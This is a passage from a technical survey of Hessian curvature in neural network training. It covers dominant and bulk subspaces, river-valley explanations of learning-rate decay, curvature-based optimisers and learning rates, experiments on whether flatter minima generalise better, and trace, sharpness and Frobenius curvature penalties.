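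Some flat directions are not useful for learning, because moving along them doesn't change what the network does. These include symmetries and changes to weights attached to blank pixels. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) also tests training in restricted subspaces and reports that SGD makes no progress in "the bulk". However, it defines the bulk by the derivative of the final weights with respect to the initial ones, not by the Hessian. In the same experiments, restricting training to other subspaces of about 750 and 1,000 dimensions did little harm to the network's test loss.

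### A steep-sided valley

Song and colleagues explain the puzzle with a two-weight loss, L = ½(1000x² + y²). Its surface is a long valley with steep sides in the x direction and a floor that slopes gently down along y. They randomly add or subtract 100xy at each step to imitate mini-batches, and the two versions of the loss average to L.

With η = 0.0001, well below the stability limit of 0.002, each SGD step multiplies x by 0.9 and then adds or subtracts 0.01y. The two effects balance when x fluctuates by about 0.023y. At y = 1, the gradient of L is then typically 23 across the valley and 1 along it, which gives an f_top of 0.998. The cosine of the angle between the downhill direction and the path to the minimum is only about 0.07. The valley therefore reproduces both the concentration of the gradient in the sharp direction and its weak alignment with the path to the minimum.

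It also shows where the first-order argument fails. At y = 1, an average step's movement down the valley side lowers the loss by 0.05, but the random kick raises it by the same amount. Movement along the floor lowers the loss by 0.0001, which is 500 times less, but nothing cancels it. Dom-SGD keeps only the movement down the side and the kick, whose effects on the loss cancel, while Bulk-SGD keeps the movement along the floor.

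If this explanation is right, the alignment should vanish without the noise. When Song and colleagues switched a network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent, the share of the gradient in the dominant subspace immediately dropped to nearly zero. It returned when they switched back. The weights followed nearly the same path under both methods, although the gradients were almost perpendicular.

At the edge of stability, the gradient aligns with the dominant subspace even in full-batch training, because the weights oscillate along the top eigenvectors, as the previous section described. These oscillations hold the sharpness down. Song and colleagues found that Bulk-SGD increased sharpness faster than ordinary SGD, while Dom-SGD reduced it. So although the dominant part of the step contributes little to lowering the loss directly, it influences which part of the landscape the weights move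 into.

### River valleys and learning-rate decay

The valley picture also explains an unusual loss curve in language-model training. Under a warmup-stable-decay schedule, the learning rate stays high for most of the run and then drops quickly over roughly the last tenth. The loss stays relatively high during the constant phase and falls sharply during the decay. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to a loss landscape shaped like a river valley. A high learning rate moves the weights quickly along the river but also throws them up the hillsides, which raises the loss and hides their progress. The loss falls during the decay because the weights settle back toward the river.

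In the two-weight valley at y = 1, the floor contributes 0.5 to the loss and the swings contribute about 0.26. Cutting the learning rate η to a tenth of its value removes nine tenths of the swings' contribution within a few hundred steps, so the loss falls from 0.76 to about 0.53 while y hardly moves.

Wen and colleagues define the river as a curve on which the gradient points along the flattest eigenvector of the Hessian. They prove that gradient descent stays near this curve and moves along it at a speed proportional to η. They also prove that, with noise, the extra loss from the hillsides grows in proportion to η. The theorems assume that every direction except one is steep, whereas real spectra have a few steep directions and a vast number of flat ones. The one-dimensional river is therefore a simplification of a flat region with many dimensions.

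The picture's predictions still hold in real language models. On the straight line between two checkpoints from the constant phase, the loss dips in the middle, as it would between points on opposite hillsides. Between two checkpoints from the decay phase, it falls steadily. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* also reports visualizations of the landscape that support this account. Averaging the weights over many steps should cancel the swings without any decay, and Song, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Through the River*, note that it does make a decay phase unnecessary but requires extra memory.

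A finished run is usually extended from the weights it had before the decay phase. In the theory, the decay phase also makes some progress along the river, so Wen and colleagues continued from the decayed weights instead. For models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters and budgets of 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens, a single run extended this way did about as well as separate runs with a cosine schedule tuned for each budget. It also reached a lower validation loss than a run extended from the weights before the decay.

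*Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, by Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026), works out the size of the swings in every eigenvector direction. The usual theory treats mini-batch noise as random forces acting on a fixed surface. Ignashin and colleagues instead let the surface change at every step, as it does when each mini-batch has its own loss. In one dimension, with average curvature λ and a variance Γ in curvature between batches, the swings stay bounded only if

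η < 2λ/(λ² + Γ)

If λ is 100 and the curvature has a standard deviation of 100 across batches, the learning rate limit is 0.01, half the full-batch limit of 0.02.

When there are many weights and gradient noise is assumed to be proportional to curvature, the variance of the weights along a sharp direction levels off at about ½ηγ, however sharp the direction is. Here η is the learning rate and γ is a constant. The variance takes roughly 1/(2ηλ) steps to level off, where λ is the Hessian eigenvalue for that direction, so it keeps growing for much longer along a nearly flat direction. At η = 0.01, it levels off after about 5 steps for an eigenvalue of 10 and 50,000 steps for an eigenvalue of 0.001.

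The team tested the first prediction on a language model with 6.6 million weights by starting 50 SGD runs from the same point. Along the top 20 eigenvectors, the variance levelled off at about the same value regardless of the eigenvalue, and that value grew in proportion to the learning rate. They could check the flat directions only in a much smaller model. The theory also describes a point where the average gradient is zero, so the movement it predicts along flat directions is random. The work therefore supports the idea that the loss landscape is shaped like a valley, but it can't show that useful learning happens along the valley floor.

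### What do the directions store?

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) deleted directions from the weights of a trained model, OLMo-2 7B, to find out what those directions contribute. They estimated curvature with K-FAC, which treats each weight matrix separately. It computes one matrix describing how the inputs vary together and another describing how the gradients at the outputs vary together, then finds the eigenvectors of both. Each direction in weight space pairs one input eigenvector with one output eigenvector, and its estimated curvature is the product of their eigenvalues. For a weight matrix with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the two matrices K-FAC computes have a million entries each, while the corresponding Hessian block has a trillion.

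The estimate approximates the Gauss-Newton term of the full Hessian and leaves out the residual term, which Papyan found to be the larger one late in the training of an image classifier. It therefore contains no negative curvature. It also ignores interactions between weight matrices and assumes that inputs and output gradients vary independently.

Earlier studies linked memorisation with high curvature because the loss on a memorised example rises steeply when the weights change. Merullo and colleagues argue that averaging over the data reverses this link. If a direction matters for only one passage in a million, and its curvature on that passage is 1,000, its average curvature is 0.001. A direction with a curvature of 1 on every passage has an average curvature of 1. Directions that many inputs share should therefore look sharp, and directions that serve a single passage should look flat.

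To test this, they removed the flattest components from two weight matrices in each of three late layers, keeping enough of the sharpest to retain 60% of the estimated curvature. They then prompted the model with the beginnings of passages it had memorised and counted how often it continued them exactly. The table compares this edit with BalancedSubnet, a method that learns from examples of what to forget, and with a version of the edit that ignores curvature and removes the smallest singular values of the weight matrices instead. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

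| Model | Training passages recited | Historical quotations recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Flattest components removed | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Smallest singular values removed | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

The curvature edit generalised much better than BalancedSubnet to quotations that neither method had used. But removing small singular values worked almost as well in this model, so the result is only moderate evidence that curvature itself is the right way to sort directions. In a version with one billion weights, the curvature edit had a clearer lead on the quotations, at 27.7% against 39.6%. Perplexity rose by a fifth in the larger model, so the flat components held more than memorised passages.

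The edit affected other abilities unevenly. The edited model kept 95% to 106% of its original score on logical reasoning and 93% to 99% on questions that came with the source text. It kept 74% to 86% on questions it had to answer from memory, and 66% to 74% on mathematics. On one math problem, it repeated the original model's reasoning exactly but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It retained common facts better than rare ones, and its accuracy at matching companies with their chief executives fell by 78%.

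Merullo and colleagues could run a cleaner test on an image classifier because they had trained it with random labels on a tenth of its images. After the edit, the classifier gave the memorised wrong label for 3.5% of those images, down from 81.6%, and the true label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

These findings partly match a suggestion by Wen and colleagues, who studied a simple model that predicts each token from the one before. In that model, nearly certain continuations, such as facts, lie along the river, and continuations with many plausible options create the steep hillsides. This seems reasonable because confident predictions add little curvature.

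The sharp components that Merullo and colleagues kept probably number far more than the ten or so directions of a dominant subspace, and most of them would count as bulk in the experiments of Song and colleagues, so the result doesn't show that reasoning resides in the outliers. Merullo and colleagues also studied which directions of the finished weights matter, whereas Song and colleagues studied which movements lower the loss during training.

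### Learning rates set from curvature

An optimiser can use curvature information without changing the objective. The simplest approach is to measure the curvature along each update, called the directional sharpness λ_dir, and set the learning rate η to match. The second-order approximation of the loss is lowest at η = 1/λ_dir, and a step with η = 2/λ_dir should leave the loss unchanged.

In *Stepping on the Edge*, Roulet, Agarwala and colleagues (2024) compared these rules in full-batch training on several networks and datasets. The rule η = 1/λ_dir often gave a larger immediate decrease in the loss than a tuned constant learning rate, but it did worse in the long run. So did a line search, which tries step sizes until the loss falls enough. Under both methods, the learning rate shrank about a thousandfold while the sharpness kept rising. The rule η = 2/λ_dir outperformed both methods and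 the tuned constant rate.

Roulet and colleagues explain the difference by self-stabilisation, in which swings across the valley push the sharpness back down. If a tuner holds the product of η and the sharpness at 1.9, the swings shrink by 10% at every step and soon vanish. Nothing then opposes progressive sharpening, so the tuner has to keep lowering η. Cohen and colleagues had seen the same weakness when they reset η to 1/λmax at each step. With η = 2/λ_dir the swings persist, and in the experiments the sharpness fell slightly. The learning rate rose early in training and then levelled off, much like the warm-up that practitioners normally set by hand.

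The advantage is less clear in mini-batch training, where sharpness rises less and line searches on single batches tend to pick larger steps than they would on the full data. Both effects can improve the older rules' results for reasons unrelated to their design.

### Different step sizes for different directions

A single learning rate has to be small enough for the sharpest direction, so an obvious improvement is to take longer steps along the flat ones. Momentum and Adam already do this to some extent. Song and colleagues measured the effect with an effective learning rate, the rate plain gradient descent would need to move as far as the optimizer does along the dominant or bulk part of the gradient. The averages below cover the first 1,000 steps of full-batch training of the film-review transformer.

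| Optimiser | Effective rate, dominant subspace | Effective rate, bulk subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.007 | 0.083 |
| Adam without momentum | 0.033 | 0.467 |
| Adam | 0.0004 | 2.664 |

The momentum row roughly matches a simple calculation. With β = 0.9, a constant gradient builds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times its size, which would give an effective rate of 0.1. A gradient that flips sign at every step shrinks to 1/(1 + 0.9) = 0.53 times its size, which would give a rate of 0.005. Training was faster when the effective rate in the bulk was higher, but the rate in the dominant directions had no such relation to speed.

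Optimisers with a diagonal preconditioner divide each weight's step by an estimate of that weight's curvature. AdaHessian and Sophia compute this estimate from second derivatives. A common method estimates the diagonal of H much as Hutchinson's estimator estimates the trace, but keeps the product for each weight separate instead of adding the products up. Sophia also caps each weight's step, because a curvature estimate near zero would otherwise make the step very large.

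A diagonal can capture only sharp directions that line up with individual weights. At the minimum a = b = 1 of the two-weight network, the eigenvalues are 4 and 0, but both diagonal entries are 2, so a diagonal method treats the two weights alike and gains nothing. It is more likely to help when a top eigenvector involves only a few weights, as Marjankowska and colleagues observed under Adam.

Even a rough estimate of the Hessian's diagonal may help when gradients are hard to obtain. *Curvature-Aware Zeroth-Order Optimization for Memory-Efficient Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) adapted a small added part of an image classifier to corrupted photographs, estimating gradients only from changes in the loss after random shifts of the weights. The top 20 eigenvalues accounted for over 96% of the spectrum's total, and their subspace changed slowly, so the method made smaller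 shifts where the curvature was high and larger ones where it was low. Average accuracy rose from 55.5% without adaptation to 69.0%, against 67.5% for the best competing method that also avoids computing gradients. The curvature estimate was a running average of squared gradients, much like Adam's, and the competing methods differ in other ways, so the margin doesn't measure the value of curvature alone.

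BSFA, a method by Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), splits the update from any optimiser into its dominant and bulk parts, multiplies the dominant part by α and the bulk part by γ, and adds them back together. Sagun and colleagues had proposed something close to this in 2016. In a small transformer, raising α caused more loss spikes without speeding up training. Setting γ to 3 made training much faster, but tripling both parts made it diverge.

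The gap in the spectrum limits how much a method can enlarge the bulk steps. Suppose the sharpness is 100, the largest eigenvalue in the bulk is 20, and the learning rate is at its limit of 0.02. On a quadratic loss, the bulk steps can then grow at most fivefold before the bulk becomes unstable. If the eigenvalues decline smoothly, as in the power-law account, the possible increase depends on how many directions the method treats as dominant.

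Zhou and colleagues used BSFA with α = 0.5 and γ = 4 to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet on CIFAR-100. In both cases, BSFA needed 50 passes through the data to match the accuracy that well-tuned SGD with momentum reached in 200. This fourfold reduction in passes doesn't account for the heavy computation needed to find the top eigenvectors with the Lanczos method every ten steps.

For larger models, Zhou and colleagues estimate the dominant subspace from the optimiser's recent updates. The weights swing back and forth across the valley but move steadily along it, so the directions in which recent updates vary most should be the sharp ones. In the small transformer, this method gave nearly the same subspace as Lanczos, and training went about equally well. Using this estimate, BSFA was about twice as fast as AdamW, a common version of Adam with weight decay, for language models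 of 72 and 134 million weights and for a small vision transformer on ImageNet. The paper describes the baseline for the language models as "vanilla AdamW", and more careful tuning of its learning rate might narrow the gap. These models are also tiny by current standards, so the speed-up may not carry over to much larger ones.

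## Do flatter solutions generalise better?

The optimisers above use curvature to train faster, but most proposals to put curvature into the training objective aim to improve performance on new data. They assume that a flat solution, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, generalises better than a sharp one with the same training loss. A sound theoretical argument supports a version of this assumption, and the assumption holds in some experiments with small-batch SGD. It does not hold in general, partly because sharpness also depends on the scale of the weights and on how confident the network's predictions are.

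### The argument for flatness

The simplest argument that flatter solutions generalise better treats the test loss as the training loss shifted slightly sideways, since the two average over different examples. In one dimension, a shift of 0.1 raises the loss at the old minimum by ½λ(0.1)², where λ is the curvature. This is 0.5 if λ is 100, but only 0.005 if λ is 1. However, the argument assumes that sharp and flat minima shift by the same distance. If the test data instead add the same slope g to both losses, each minimum moves by g/λ and the excess loss is g²/(2λ), which is smaller at the sharper minimum.

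In *Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) define a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant. They argue that weights in such a region need little precision, so they take fewer bits to describe, and that solutions with a shorter description length should overfit less. If the loss may rise by δ, a weight with curvature λ can be off by up to √(2δ/λ). Raising λ from 1 to 100 therefore requires ten times the precision, or about 3.3 more bits for that weight.

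PAC-Bayes theory turns a similar idea into a bound on the test loss. Let P be a distribution over weights chosen before seeing the training data, and let Q be the trained weights plus random noise. With high probability,

average test loss under Q ≤ average training loss under Q + KL(Q‖P)/β + C

Here KL(Q‖P) measures how much Q differs from P, β is a positive constant, often proportional to the number of training examples, and C does not depend on Q. If the noise has variance σ² in every weight, the average training loss under Q is about L(w) + ½σ² · trace(H), because the gradient term averages to zero. The bound is tighter when the noise barely raises the training loss.

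Wang, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization*, minimised a bound of this kind. Apart from constants and small terms, they arrived at

L(w) + ‖w‖²/(2βσ²) + ½σ² · trace(H)

where σ² is now the variance of P. The middle term is ordinary weight decay and the last is a curvature penalty. They derived the formula for adversarial training, in which an attacker alters the inputs, but it covers ordinary training if the attacker may change nothing.

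The bound supports a narrower claim than the premise, because it concerns networks with noise in their weights and contains the trace, not the sharpness λmax. Lowering an upper bound also does not necessarily lower the test loss. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) give the example of the VC dimension, a classical measure of a model's capacity. It appears in bounds of this type, yet models with a higher VC dimension typically generalise better in practice.

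### Large batches and sharp solutions

The best-known evidence for the premise concerns batch size. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016), Keskar and colleagues found that large batches reduced performance on new data by up to 5%, even in smaller networks, and that the drop went along with markedly sharper solutions. Hessians were expensive to compute, so they searched a small box around each solution for the highest loss. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) gives their measure as

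100 · (highest loss in the box − L(w)) / (1 + L(w))

Keskar and colleagues measured sharpness by how much the loss can rise within a box around the solution. At a minimum of the loss, this measure is closely tied to λmax when the box is small. They suggested that the noise of small batches drives the weights out of sharp minima.

Larger batches also mean fewer updates per pass through the data. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), later work traced the accuracy gap to the smaller number of updates and closed it by adjusting that number. With suitable learning rates, batches of up to 8,192 images did not reduce accuracy on ImageNet. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) also notes that small batches move the weights further from their starting point. Sharpness may therefore correlate with lower accuracy without causing it. Sagun's team found no ridge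 between its small-batch and large-batch solutions, so the two kinds need not lie in separate basins.

### One function, two sharpnesses

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, raised a more basic objection, which is that weights that compute the same function can differ greatly in sharpness. The two-weight network is an example. Its loss here is L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², where the factor ½ halves the eigenvalues given earlier. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both multiply the input by 1, so they compute the same function and generalise equally well. But the Hessian's eigenvalues at any minimum are w₁² + w₂² and 0, so the sharpness is 2 at the first and 100.01 at the second.

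ReLU networks allow the same rescaling between a unit's incoming and outgoing weights. Dinh and colleagues prove that, in a network with one hidden layer, any minimum with a non-zero Hessian can be rescaled into an arbitrarily sharp minimum that computes the same function. In deeper networks, rescaling can make many Hessian eigenvalues large at once.

Defining flatness as the volume of the low-loss region around a minimum doesn't distinguish the two minima in the example. The loss stays below 0.005 wherever w₁w₂ is between 0.9 and 1.1. This strip runs along the curve w₁w₂ = 1, and its area between w₁ = 1 and w₁ = X is 0.2 · ln X, which grows without limit as X increases. Both minima lie in this strip, so they are equally flat by this definition.

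The example refutes the claim that sharp solutions must generalise badly. It leaves open whether flat solutions generalise well, because rescaling can't reduce the sharpness of this function below 2. Networks that normalise their weights or signals have no such lower limit, because scaling up the weights before a normalisation step can make the loss arbitrarily flat.

The objection doesn't invalidate the PAC-Bayes bound, because the two networks behave differently when noise is added to their weights. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each weight raises the average loss to 0.01 at (1, 1) and to 0.50 at (10, 0.1). The bound is valid for both but looser for the second. However, it applies to the noisy networks, and people normally use networks without such noise.

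### Two replies

One reply is to measure sharpness relative to the size of the weights. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) multiplies the largest eigenvalue of each layer's own block of the Hessian by the squared length of that layer's weights. Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues proposed in 2021, lets each weight move in proportion to its size and records how far the loss can rise. Both give the same value at the two minima:

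| Measure | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, λmax | 2 | 100.01 |
| Highest loss within a distance of 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.50 |
| Layer eigenvalue × squared layer weight | 1 | 1 |
| Highest loss if each weight changes by up to 10% | 0.022 | 0.022 |

The other reply is that training rarely produces such lopsided weights, so comparisons within one training setup can still be informative. *Flatness is a False Friend* (Granziol, 2020) adds that rescaling distorts the gradient just as much as the Hessian, yet gradient descent still finds good solutions. Whether sharpness predicts performance in practice therefore has to be tested by experiment, and in Granziol's own experiments it was a poor predictor.

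### Confidence makes a solution look flat

With cross-entropy loss, a classifier can become flatter just by becoming more confident, because the factor p(1 − p) shrinks. For instance, if the logit of a two-class classifier is a single weight w, the curvature on a correctly classified example is about 0.0066 at w = 5 and about 0.000045 at w = 10. Doubling the weight makes the loss almost 150 times flatter without changing any classification. In a deep network, larger weights also increase the derivatives of the outputs, but Granziol argues that the exponential fall in p(1 − p) eventually outweighs this growth.

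L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, should therefore make solutions sharper, though it usually improves accuracy on new data. Granziol tested this first on logistic regression with MNIST digits:

| L2 strength | Validation accuracy | Sharpness | Mean eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.48% | 12.26 | 0.0132 |
| 0.0001 | 94.00% | 14.17 | 0.0153 |
| 0.0005 | 94.08% | 15.84 | 0.0171 |

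The penalty itself adds at most 0.001 to the curvature in each direction, too little to explain the increase. The accuracy differences are small, but rescaling can't confound the comparison because the model has no hidden layers.

Larger networks showed bigger effects. On CIFAR-100, regularisation raised the validation accuracy of a 164-layer residual network from 73.12% to 77.36%. It also raised the Frobenius norm of the Hessian, the square root of the sum of its squared eigenvalues, from 0.00005 to 0.003. For a wide residual network with 36.5 million weights, the regularised solution was over five percentage points more accurate and almost 30 times sharper. Both networks use batch normalisation, so part of the difference in sharpness may come from rescaling. Weight decay shrinks the weights, which can produce the kind of rescaling Dinh and colleagues constructed by hand.

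Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, had already found that sharper solutions can generalise better. They penalised the largest singular value of each weight matrix, which limits how much a layer can amplify changes in its input. They compared this penalty with weight decay, adversarial training and no regularisation, using batches of 64 and 4,096, and measured sharpness for a DenseNet on CIFAR-100. Without regularisation, larger batches gave sharper solutions and lower accuracy, as Keskar and colleagues had found. But the regularised networks tended to be sharper and more accurate than the unregularised ones, and those with the singular-value penalty were the sharpest. With large batches they were also the most accurate, at 69.7% against 63.9% without regularisation. With small batches, weight decay did slightly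 better, at 71.8% against 70.9% for the singular-value penalty, so greater sharpness didn't consistently go with higher accuracy either.

Training time has a similar effect. In *The effects of Hessian eigenvalue spectral density type*, Gabdullin (2025) kept training a vision transformer after its accuracy had stopped changing. All its eigenvalues shrank towards zero, but its accuracy on a second dataset stayed practically the same. For a small ResNet, the checkpoint with the lowest sharpness had 55.4% accuracy on the second dataset. Gabdullin's alternative way of choosing a checkpoint, based on the ratio of the most negative eigenvalue to the largest positive one, gave 56.9%.

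That ratio can also fail. One published vision transformer had a spectrum dominated by negative eigenvalues, which indicates poor training by Gabdullin's criteria, yet it reached 82% on a fresh ImageNet test set. Gabdullin attributes such spectra to optimisers that average or clip gradients, and recommends against using the criteria in those cases. This explanation is incomplete, because the Hessian depends only on the weights, the data and the loss, so clipping can affect it only by changing the weights that training reaches. A single checkpoint can also be misleading, since in one run the spectrum switched from mostly positive to mostly negative between two consecutive passes through the data.

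### Lowering sharpness on purpose

If low sharpness causes good generalisation, different ways of lowering it should all help. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022) tested this in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* by changing one training setting at a time and stopping each run at 99% training accuracy. Most of their experiments used a VGG11 on CIFAR-10, with a small batch size of 100 and a large one of 5,000. The dropout tests used a small fully connected network on FashionMNIST.

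| Change | Effect on sharpness | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate, small batches | falls | rises |
| Higher learning rate, large batches | falls | levels off |
| Higher learning rate and batch size in proportion, small batches | falls | about the same |
| Stronger SAM, small batches | falls | rises |
| Stronger SAM, large batches | falls | no gain, sometimes a loss |
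| Dropout well above 0.2 | falls | falls |
| Batch normalisation at high learning rates | about the same | rises |

Kaur and colleagues reproduced the two small-batch results usually cited as evidence that flat minima generalise better, in which accuracy rises as sharpness falls. The correlation disappears when the batches are large. Some small-batch and large-batch runs ended with similar sharpness, but the small-batch runs were clearly more accurate, which is evidence against the explanation that sharpness only matters once it is low enough.

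None of these changes affects sharpness alone. Very high dropout, for example, may damage a network in ways that hide a benefit from flatness. The learning-rate results are harder to dismiss, because the same change lowered sharpness at both batch sizes but kept improving accuracy at only one. The evidence is also limited because the experiments cover only λmax, not the trace. In addition, SAM did help with large batches when the VGG11 had batch normalisation, though that result comes from a single run per setting.

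### Transformers and larger datasets

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether adaptive sharpness, which avoids the rescaling problem, predicts test error in more modern settings. They also tried dividing each example's logits by their standard deviation, so that confidence alone couldn't lower the measure. They compared models within groups that shared an architecture and a training set. Their rank correlation is the share of model pairs in which the sharper model has the higher test error, minus the share in which it has the lower. If flatter minima generalise better, this correlation should be clearly positive.

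| Models | What varied | Correlation between sharpness and test error |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | augmentation, weight decay, dropout and related settings | near zero or negative |
| 72 CLIP image models, nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet | learning rate, length of training, augmentation and others | no useful prediction on ImageNet, negative on altered or unusual images |
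| 50 BERT language models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another | random seed only | at most 0.04 |
| ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 | learning rate, augmentation, mixing of images, SAM | strong within one augmentation recipe, 0.30 or −0.36 overall |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | the same | not strongly positive even within a recipe, as low as −0.68 overall |

A correlation of 0.04 means that the sharper of two models has the higher error about 52% of the time. The BERT result is informative because the models' accuracy varied widely on harder test sentences, from 5% to 55% on one type. The flattest models were not reliably the best either, so the results also count against the weaker claim that low sharpness is enough for good generalisation.

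Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 CIFAR-10 networks of each type and kept those with at most 1% training error, which addresses the concern that the ImageNet models were too far from a minimum for sharpness to mean much. They found that adaptive sharpness mainly tracked the learning rate, with higher rates giving flatter solutions. A high learning rate often helps when a ResNet is trained from scratch, so flatness appears to help. But when CLIP is fine-tuned, a high learning rate destroys features it learned from a much larger dataset, so the flatter models do worse on unusual images.

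A linear model whose coefficients are products of two weights, βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, shows why no single sharpness measure can work everywhere. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then with suitable scaling, average-case adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the absolute coefficients, and worst-case adaptive sharpness equals the largest absolute coefficient. For coefficients (1.5, 0) and (1, 1), the average-case values are 1.5 and 2, while the worst-case values are 1.5 and 1. The sparse solution is therefore flatter by the average-case measure but sharper by the worst-case one. Which measure is the better guide to generalisation depends on whether the true coefficients are sparse, and that cannot be determined from the Hessian. In an experiment with 200 such models and a sparse target, the average-case measure had a correlation of about 0.8 with test loss.

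The BERT test concerns fine-tuning, so it provides little evidence about pre-training a large language model. Merullo found that memorised passages in OLMo-2 7B depended mostly on flat directions, which suggests that a flat loss doesn't rule out memorisation. But this finding comes from comparing directions within one model, so it doesn't directly test whether flatter solutions generalise better than sharper ones.

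Some newer evidence supports the link between flatness and generalisation. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) derives a formula for an upper bound on λmax and finds that the bound is associated with test performance. About 90% of the solutions had small bounds, and those with large bounds had badly distorted decision boundaries. Extreme sharpness may therefore be a useful warning of poor generalisation, even if modest differences in sharpness are little help in choosing between two ordinary solutions.

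### Adversarial training

Adversarial training minimises the loss on inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to raise that loss as much as possible. It often leads to robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images drops late in training while the training loss keeps falling. In *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (2024), Xu and Zhang compared adversarial training with standard training in a residual network on CIFAR-10. They cut the learning rate tenfold after 100 passes through the data and again after 150.

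Between the two cuts, the top eigenvalues of the adversarial loss grew fourfold, and performance on attacked test images got worse. In standard training the eigenvalues also grew after the first cut, but fell almost to zero after the second. Xu and Zhang prove, under their assumptions, that a solution with a sufficiently low adversarial loss must have some large eigenvalues, and so can't be flat in every direction, because the gradients of different examples line up along shared features. A variant of adversarial training that suppresses curvature reduced the overfitting but left a higher training loss, which suggests that it also removed some curvature needed to fit the training data.

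The comparison with standard training is not entirely fair, because the two Hessians are computed from different losses. Adversarially perturbed images stay hard to classify, so the network's growing confidence flattens the adversarial loss less than the standard loss.

Xu and Zhang explain robust overfitting with a PAC-Bayes bound in which each eigenvalue λ is multiplied by the variance s² of the weights along its eigenvector. Once the variance has settled, their formula is

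λs² = ηγ / [(1 − κ)(2 − ηλ/(1 + κ))]

where η is the learning rate, γ the variance of the gradient noise in that direction and κ the momentum coefficient. Far below the stability limit, the term ηλ/(1 + κ) is negligible and λ almost drops out of the right-hand side, because the weights fluctuate less in sharper directions. An increase in λs² must then come mostly from gradient noise, which doubled between the two cuts. Growing curvature may accompany robust overfitting without being its main cause.

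### Correlation or cause?

The correlation between flatness and generalisation holds for convolutional networks trained from scratch on small image datasets, with small batches, a fixed augmentation recipe and similar training error. It weakens or reverses when the comparison includes different regularisers, large batches, vision transformers or fine-tuned models. Even where the correlation holds, flatness may not be the cause of better generalisation, because high learning rates and small batches add noise to SGD, and that noise can both lower sharpness and improve generalisation.

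Low λmax is not a general cause of good generalisation. Rescaling changes it without changing the function, and Kaur and colleagues lowered it in several ways that did not improve generalisation. It is less clear whether lowering the trace or scale-invariant measures helps, because most of the evidence against them is correlational. A curvature penalty might still improve a network through some other effect, so justifying its use requires direct comparisons with well-tuned training without it.

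## How can curvature be written into the training objective?

The most direct method adds a curvature penalty to the training loss:

J(w) = L(w) + μR(H(w))

Here R is a number computed from the Hessian, such as its trace, and μ is a constant that sets the penalty's strength. Other methods avoid computing R by replacing the loss at the current weights with the average or highest loss at nearby weights, which is larger where the loss curves more. The best-known of these, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), produces better image classifiers than ordinary training, even with equal compute. In language models, the clearest benefit so far is that a model loses less of its ability when it is later fine-tuned or compressed.

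A curvature penalty moves the weights to places where the curvature is lower, sometimes making the fit worse. In the two-weight network with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², for example, a trace penalty selects w₁ = w₂, and with μ = 0.01 it also lowers the network's output from the correct value of 1 to 0.98. The penalty has no effect on an exactly quadratic loss, because H is the same everywhere.

### Sharpness, trace or Frobenius norm

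To train on J, the optimiser needs the gradient of R. Let ∇λᵢ be the gradient of the i-th eigenvalue with respect to the weights. If the eigenvalues are distinct, the three most natural choices of R have these gradients:

- Sharpness: ∇λmax
- Trace: ∇λ₁ + ∇λ₂ + … + ∇λₙ
- Squared Frobenius norm: 2λ₁∇λ₁ + 2λ₂∇λ₂ + … + 2λₙ∇λₙ

A sharpness penalty acts only on the largest eigenvalue, an outlier in the spectrum. A trace penalty pushes all eigenvalues down equally, so it makes negative ones more negative. A Frobenius penalty pushes each eigenvalue towards zero in proportion to its size.

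Suppose a network with a million weights has ten outliers at 10 and a bulk at 0.0005.

| Penalty | Value | Share due to the outliers | Effect on a negative eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | 10 | all of it, from one outlier | none |
| Trace | 600 | 17% | pushes it further below zero |
| Squared Frobenius norm | 1,000.25 | 99.98% | pushes it up towards zero |

In this example, the trace mostly measures the bulk, while the other two penalties depend almost entirely on the outliers. Where positive and negative eigenvalues nearly cancel, as in the ImageNet network that Ghorbani and colleagues measured, a trace penalty could fall well below zero without the surface becoming any flatter.

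The penalties also differ in how much computation they need. A sharpness penalty needs the top eigenvector q, which takes many Hessian-vector products to find, and then the gradient of qᵀHq with q held fixed. Once the penalty has pushed the largest eigenvalue down to the level of the second largest, the top eigenvector can switch from step to step. The other two penalties need only one product Hz with a random vector z, as in Hutchinson's estimator. Most published penalties use the trace.

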